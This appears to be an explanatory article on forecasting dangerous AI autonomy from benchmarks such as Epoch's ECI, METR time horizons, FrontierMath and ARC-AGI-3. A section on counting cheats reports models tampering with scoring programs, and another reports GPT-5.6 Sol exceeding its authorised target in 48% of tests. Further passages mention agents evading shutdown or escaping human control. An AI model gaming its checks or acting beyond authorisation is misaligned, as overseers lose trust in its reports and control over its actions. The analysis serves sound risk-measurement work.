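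Epoch AI changes every 100% score to 99.9% before fitting the ECI, because a beta distribution cannot produce exactly 1. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to the index's dependence on that choice. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% puts it 44 points above. A perfect score is evidence only that the model is somewhere above the top of the test. The effect on a model's ECI should be much smaller than 11 points, because its other scores also constrain the estimate. But the effect is mostly on the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores and are the most important for a warning system to place correctly.

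Very hard benchmarks cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models had yet scored well on them. A forecast of an ability that no model has yet shown would have to rely on this poorly measured part of the scale.

### What the overall score leaves out

GPT-6 Astra shows how much a single score can leave out. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports versions of the ECI for separate fields. Astra's overall score was 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1's and four above GPT-5.6 Sol's. It scored 170 in mathematics, a record, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI has since re-estimated the overall scores, and by November Astra's was 169. Astra scored below Fable 5.1 in software engineering despite the 99% probability that Astra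 is the more capable model.

A ranking of models by software ability would help people forecast risks from AI that writes software, but the ranking depends on who makes it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on both its general index and its coding-agent index. Within the coding index, Astra beat its predecessor, Sol, by 19 percentage points on command-line tasks but lost to it by 4 points on another set of software tasks. On the company's version of the professional tasks in Zhu's study, Astra scored about 45 points below Sol on a chess-style rating, using 24 turns per task to Sol's 45. Part of that gap may come from Astra stopping sooner, which a user could change with a different prompt or harness.

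Specialised models are a more serious blind spot. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly to break into computers would be one example. High scores can mislead too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of the top two models on the ECI met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

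Ho and colleagues noticed the same unevenness between companies. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on coding and worse on a benchmark that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They took this as weak evidence that companies aim for different strengths. If so, knowing which company made a model would give a forecaster information that the model's overall score doesn't.

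### Averaging a profile of abilities

Some researchers list the abilities that a general intelligence should have and score AI systems on each one. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from factor analysis. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

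| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total is an arithmetic mean, so a point gained in mathematics makes up for a point missing in memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to this equal weighting and asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new from one session to the next is generally intelligent. That defect lowers GPT-5's total by only 10 points out of 100.

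A geometric mean penalizes gaps much more heavily. Because it multiplies the scores together, a single zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-5 has one zero and GPT-4 has four, so both models get zero and the average shows none of the progress between them. In the ten-step example of a dangerous task, the geometric mean ranked two systems correctly where the arithmetic mean did not, but neither system had a zero.

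*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers a compromise. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and for large negative values it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. The paper computes the average for a range of exponents and uses the area under the resulting curve as the final score, so a model with even abilities does better than an uneven one with the same total. The results for the two profiles above vary a great deal:

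| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 57% |
| p = 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric mean, with each zero raised to 1% | 9% | 39% |
| Geometric mean, with each zero raised to 10% | 23% | 49% |

The last two rows have the same weakness as the ECI's treatment of perfect scores. Nobody can confidently measure the difference between 0% and 1% on a broad ability, yet that difference changes GPT-5's overall score from 0% to 39%.

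The choice between the geometric and arithmetic mean depends on whether something else can make up for a missing ability. Reynolds notes that current models get by without lasting memory because they can read very long inputs or look things up in outside storage. An agent whose harness saves notes to a file does the same. The geometric mean understates what such an agent can do, and its score of zero would falsely reassure anyone using it to measure danger. When no tool can supply the missing ability, the arithmetic mean is misleading because it lets strengths elsewhere offset a gap that would stop the agent.

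None of these averages measures autonomy directly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten abilities exclude autonomous agency, and that the definition does not state whether doing well when prompted is enough. A model could raise its total by understanding speech better without getting better at working alone for a week.

Another approach is to score the tasks as well as the models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates how much of each ability a task requires. A forecaster can then compare a model's score on each ability with what the task requires. Suppose, using the table's units for illustration, that an attack needs 7 points of reasoning, 4 of working memory and 6 of visual processing. GPT-5 has enough of the first two but too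 little visual processing, which a forecaster could not tell from its total of 57.

This suits forecasting better than an average does, because people can rate a dangerous task before any model can do it. But the ratings have to be right, and most attacks have more than one route. If the attacker can get the same information from text, the attack no longer needs 6 points of vision, and a forecast based on that requirement will give too late a date.

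### Why a correlation does not give a date

A strong general factor helps fill in missing scores. If nobody has tested a new model on some economic benchmark, the average of its other scores gives a decent estimate, and adding separate factors might improve it slightly. A general index is therefore also a reasonable way to decide which new models to put through expensive safety tests first.

Predicting a date from the same correlation is much harder, because a correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. Suppose every model's hacking ability is exactly 20 ECI points below its mathematical ability. The correlation between the two is then a perfect 1.0. But the two models that anchor the ECI scale are 20 points apart and came out about 14 months apart, so at that pace models would reach any given level in hacking more than a year after reaching it in mathematics. Astra's actual gap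 between mathematics and software is 6 points, or about four months at the same pace. A forecaster can estimate such a lag only by testing the dangerous ability itself, and then has to assume that the lag will stay the same.

Being behind the leaders doesn't make a model safe either, because what it can do depends on its level of skill, not its rank. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Within weeks, Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using published security fixes that had not yet reached users.

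The correlations also come from models that companies trained in broadly similar ways and chose to release. Most leading developers work on mathematics, coding and general knowledge at the same time, which is probably one reason the scores rise together. A developer could produce a model whose scores don't follow this pattern by training it mostly on hacking or by keeping hacking material out of its training.

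No benchmark in Zhu's table was built to measure a dangerous ability or what a model does without permission. Unauthorised action depends on a model's inclinations as well as its skill, so there is little reason to expect it to follow the general factor. A forecaster with only a general index could not reliably predict a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the AI Security Institute's July tests.

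## Forecasts from expert exams and the length of software tasks

Many forecasters extrapolate from one field in which AI systems are already strong, rather than from a general index. Two popular choices are scores on expert exams, especially in mathematics, and the length of the software tasks that a model can finish. An exam has a fixed list of questions, so models eventually answer them all correctly. Task length appeals to forecasters partly because it has no obvious maximum.

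### After a model finishes the exam

When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A straight line through these two scores rises by 6.6 percentage points a month and passes 100% within two weeks of Astra's release.

Tier 4 is now saturated. A better model can gain at most 2.4 points, and even those may not measure ability, since one or two faulty questions would keep a perfect model below 100%.

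At launch the exam had the opposite problem. When a model solves only one problem in twenty, a couple of lucky answers can change its score by a large fraction, and a trend fitted to such scores is mostly noise. Forecasters could therefore extrapolate usefully from Tier 4 for little more than a year, and probably less. They can switch to a harder exam, but its scores are on a different scale.

A forecaster who had predicted every Tier 4 score correctly would still not have known at what score a model could break into a company's network. Strength in mathematics doesn't guarantee strength even in software, where Lee found that Astra trailed Fable 5.1.

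### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, replaced the exam percentage with the time horizon. The time horizon here is the length of task at which a model fails half the time. It puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale, and it is measured in hours, so a forecaster can compare it with the length of a real job.

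The study began with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and related work. The shortest took people about a second and the longest 30 hours.

| Time a person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write the program |
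| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster |

Next, the researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so one very slow person doesn't distort it much. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

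Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues marked every run as a success or a failure. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, of the same form as the ECI formula but with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

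OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average β at roughly 0.6. For a 55-minute task, which is one halving below the horizon, the exponent is −0.6 and the predicted success rate is 65%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Length of task | Predicted success of o3 |
|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 80% |
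| 55 minutes | 65% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

The first row agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. METR doesn't report a horizon at 99%, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about agents that have to survive for months without a fatal mistake. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

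o3's horizon of 110 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, and when models succeed they are usually several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

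This pattern limits how much retries help. If every try at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, five tries would solve 97% of the tasks. Under the pattern METR describes, with a 50% chance per try on the mixed tasks, five tries would solve about 66%. An attacker who can retry freely therefore gains much less than you would expect from the horizon alone.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, the oldest model, had a horizon of two seconds.

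They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI, and a set that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together but hardly changes the slope.

### METR runs short of long tasks

As models improved, the original tasks soon became too easy. METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The long tasks are the ones that distinguish the newest models from each other, so the most recent part of the trend depended mainly on estimates.

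Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because horizons rose for recent models and fell for older ones, the measured doubling time since 2023 shortened by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, even though progress itself had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

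Version 1.1 remained useful for only a few months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Like the exam, the task set had become too easy to measure the strongest models well, even though the horizon itself has no maximum value.

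Small decisions about the analysis have larger effects near that limit. METR (2026) reports that correcting one curve-fitting mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of older models.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that would move a forecast date by only about five months. A change in the doubling time matters more for longer-range forecasts.

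The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks are, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related worry that consistent errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could make the 2025 speed-up look larger or smaller than it was.

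A doubling in task length may also reflect more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Version 1.1 puts GPT-4 at under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) at an hour, so part of the growth between them was easier to achieve than it looks on the chart.

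Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but their result weakens the case for treating the horizon as a steady measure of ability. Another flat stretch could exist among tasks that take weeks, where one small improvement would raise a model's horizon from 40 hours to 400. Nobody has measured enough human times on tasks that long to rule this out.

### Counting the runs in which a model cheats

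A model can pass a task without doing it, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. METR changed or removed some tasks for version 1.1 because they made this kind of cheating too easy. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning during METR's evaluation found many cases of cheating. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores.

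In June 2026 METR found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted the model's cheating. A made-up case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model makes 100 runs at eight-hour tasks, with 40 honest successes, 40 failures and 20 cheats. With β at 0.6, its results at this length imply:

| How testers count the 20 cheats | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
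| As failures | 40% | 5 hours |
| Left out | 50% | 8 hours |
| As successes | 60% | 13 hours |

Every row shows the same model, but its position on the trend varies by more than five months, assuming one doubling every four months.

None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating attempts as failures accurately records what the model did but may understate its ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with software it didn't write. Leaving them out inflates the score of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

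The cheats are also evidence for forecasting dangerous autonomy, because finding a weakness in a scoring program takes some of the same skill as finding one in a company's server. When every cheat counts as a failure, this worrying ability lowers a model's horizon. METR's method is sensible for measuring software skill, but the share of runs with cheating should be reported separately alongside the horizon.

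That share doesn't have to rise as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task went beyond its authorised target. The rate was 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, and 0% for the more capable Astra. A forecaster who assumed that longer horizons bring more unauthorised action would have predicted a higher rate for Astra.

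### Other kinds of work

All of these horizons come from software and closely related tasks. In July 2025 METR applied a version of the method to nine existing benchmarks to see whether other fields followed the same trend. Some of the benchmarks had no results for individual tasks, so METR estimated horizons from overall scores using an assumed β. METR describes each result as fairly noisy.

| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
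|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving cars (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | None |

If two fields improve at similar rates, the weaker one stays behind by about the same factor. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. If a dangerous task depends on using a screen, a forecaster who watches only software will expect it about two years too early. For example, an agent may have to get through web forms designed for people to rent servers.

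A gap like this can also close suddenly. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks. Fixing one such weakness might therefore let a model complete many more long tasks, as repairing the weak step did in the ten-step example. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 by September 2026. Without human completion times for those tasks, nobody can say how much of the two-year gap remains.

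Length is a good measure of difficulty only when longer tasks require more steps, so the method doesn't work in some fields, where longer tasks aren't much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is not very informative about the model. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps because the questions stay about the same size.

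METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It also warned that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave slower fields out of the data. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

### What a benchmark hour is worth at work

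People now commonly cite the chart as evidence of rapid AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Critics object that its tasks are too tidy to support conclusions about work in general.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated that the longest benchmark horizon on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

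METR accepts much of this criticism. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job, because METR's tasks come from a few fields, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The tasks also suit people who start without background knowledge. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors repairs to make from METR's own software projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, someone who knows the project could finish an eight-hour benchmark task in roughly half an hour to an hour and a half.

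This difference might explain a good part of Naam's factor of 33, if the companies measured length by how long their own staff would need. The choice of 80% success may explain some of it too. If a fifth of the requests from staff are impossible or too vague, even an excellent model cannot reach 80% on them, however short they are. Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates based on ECI scores, not direct measurements by METR.

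Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasting. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly 20 months at four months each. If horizons at work double as fast as horizons on benchmarks, the benchmark gives a useful early warning with a lag that people can estimate. Naam argues that they don't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The lag would then not be fixed, but four months at one company is a short record.

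Kwa and colleagues had looked for the same divergence within their own tasks. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is evidence against Naam's view, but it is limited because the test included only tasks that could be scored automatically, which excluded the messiest work.

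The lack of background knowledge also matters less for some dangers than for others. Like METR's contractors, an intruder in an unfamiliar network has no colleagues to ask and no memory of how the system was built. Benchmark horizons may therefore be a better guide to hacking than to the work of an experienced researcher, who relies on years of knowledge about a project.

### Longer tasks and tests of judgment

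On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new measurements of time horizons and an index called the MCI. The new tests include more open-ended work, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set.

The horizon has kept growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. The earlier measurements fit this fairly well. Astra came out about 16 and a half months after o3, and the horizon doubled 4.3 times in that period, from 121 minutes (in version 1.1) to 40 hours, or about once every 3.9 months. At the 2025 paper's rate of one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would not have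 reached 40 hours until the autumn of 2027.

Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its researchers score them. Its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

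METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and a year later rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than the one METR's researchers would use in their own work. Two verbal ratings are too few to extrapolate from, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain hard to establish on tasks with no clear way to check the result.

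The way companies train models probably explains much of this difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on tasks with checkable results, such as coding and mathematics. Companies can train on any tasks that METR can score automatically, or on very similar ones. The METR author concludes that a test must be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating real ability, and says this is hard to achieve.

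Success is easier to check in hacking than in research, so a week-long horizon is a stronger reason to expect capable hacking agents than to expect AI research without people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's move towards testing models on them.

### Software skill and persistence

The time horizon would be more than a depth measure if it captured a general ability to keep working towards a goal and recover from mistakes. METR's definition of a long task makes this plausible. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because people could solve them in parallel. A model can likewise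 answer each FrontierMath problem without having seen any of the others.

Kwa and colleagues also read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, to see how the models fail.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
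| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop from 12 to 2 is good evidence that o1 was better at trying something new after a mistake, which an unsupervised agent needs in any field. Failures from giving up too early doubled, but o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the two columns are not directly comparable, and GPT-4 might have given up at least as quickly on the same tasks. The samples are also small, and they are better evidence about recovery from errors than about persistence.

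The comparison across fields is evidence that horizons don't measure a purely general ability. If they depended mostly on persistence, a model that could finish a two-hour programming task should have managed more than a minute or two on tasks that required using a screen. Persistence helps little when an agent can't click accurately. The horizon is best treated as a measure of depth in software that also reflects the ability to recover from errors, though how much each contributes is unknown.

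The length of software tasks a model can complete is a better warning of autonomous hacking than a mathematics exam, because hacking needs both software skill and recovery from failed attempts. It is a weaker guide to an agent's chances of surviving outside human control, which may depend on skills that METR's tasks barely test. To measure persistence on its own, researchers would need long tasks in several fields where models have only ordinary skill. Of the fields METR compared in 2025, only computer use had short time horizons.

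## Tests on unfamiliar tasks

METR's long software tasks resemble the ones companies train their models on, so a long time horizon doesn't show how well a model would handle unfamiliar tasks. Adaptability measures are meant to test this with tasks that a model can't have practised. An agent outside human control would meet such tasks constantly, so these measures should give good warning of at least some autonomy-related risks. In 2026, scores on the best-known one, ARC-AGI-3, rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. Part of that rise came from a change in how the testers ran the models.

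### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess at a high level must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is useful for many other things. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers worked out how to play and built that knowledge into it. Similarly, winning entries in machine-learning contests are often so specialized that nobody can use them on the real problem the contest was meant to address.

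Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Value is how much we care about a task, and skill is the level the system reaches on it. Chollet measures the other three quantities relative to the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant information that training adds, so repeating what the system has already learned doesn't count. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution found in neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest rule that fits its training.

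The simplest rule that fits a system's training examples may fail on a new one. Suppose a system trains on two points on a line, −0.75 (labelled false) and 0.15 (labelled true). The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is true, that rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gives the correct answer.

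If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience, that system gets half the score under Chollet's formula. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program for a task, and no general procedure can find that program. Chollet offered the formula as a guide to building tests, and built a test whose puzzles require only knowledge that some psychologists think is innate, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

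Learning efficiency may not be the right measure for forecasting danger, since skill gained from extensive training data or built-in knowledge can do as much damage as any other kind. Chollet accepts an ordinary skill score when only the task as specified matters, but objects to it when a system has to handle situations its makers did not plan for. Skill gained from training data or built-in knowledge may therefore be enough to break into an ordinary company through familiar flaws, while evading people who are trying to shut an agent down would probably require adaptation.

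### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The first two versions of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker studies a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need an average of about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first version and 300 in the second.

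The third version replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and reserves the last 55 for a contest. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action (five keys, an undo and a click on a cell). There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

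ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each ARC-AGI-3 game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that "Humans score 100%" in its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that each game had testers who finished it, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%.

The score for each completed level is

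(person's actions ÷ agent's actions)²

where the person is roughly the median of those who finished the level. If the person took 10 actions and the agent took 100, the agent gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Here is a made-up game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Person's actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
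| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 100 | 9% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | Not finished | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not reached | 0% |

The agent finished three of the five levels but scored only 12% for the game. If it had finished all five with twice as many actions as the person, it would have scored 25%. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as the person, would average 0.7%.

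Squaring the ratio makes sense for measuring efficiency, but it understates a model's capability. An intruder that takes twice as many steps as a human hacker still gets in, unless the extra steps set off an alarm. The share of levels completed would be more useful for judging danger, and ARC Prize could report it next to the efficiency score.

### The scores from March to December

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported no progress from the next models by OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The first large gains came in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's scores on two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden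 reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
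| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the board. GPT-6.2 Astra, which got through the AI Security Institute's hardest network in all 12 runs, was the first to reach 100%.

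With adapters, the test is now saturated, just over eight months after launch. FrontierMath's Tier 4 exam took about 14 months to saturate, so a test designed around novelty can saturate at least as fast as an exam.

### A harness that threw away the model's reasoning

Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on what are essentially puzzle games. OpenAI investigated and found that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

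The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, which leaves room for at most about 40 frames. One late level in the public games takes a person about 50 moves, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard harness.

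The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. This comparison probably favors Sol, because the 7.8% record that Opus 5 had just quadrupled came from the private games, which are harder than the public ones.

ARC Prize used such a plain harness because, as it argues in its technical paper, a harness built for these games measures the intelligence of the people who built it. To check this, the foundation paid researchers to write harnesses for three public games, then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The harness evidently supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game, and the model could not find its own strategy for the second.

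Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took this kind of preparation much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes a model write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. It reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with Sol. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the figures somewhat.

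OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain nothing about the games. Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings acceptable if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He still saw a fairness problem when companies use different settings, but thought it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize reported both in its September results for Astra.

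Lost memory explains a large part of Sol's low score, but even with its memory restored, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which still discarded hidden reasoning. That was eight times Sol's result. Some of the gain may come from better note-taking, which is itself a useful skill for an agent, but there was real improvement in those two months.

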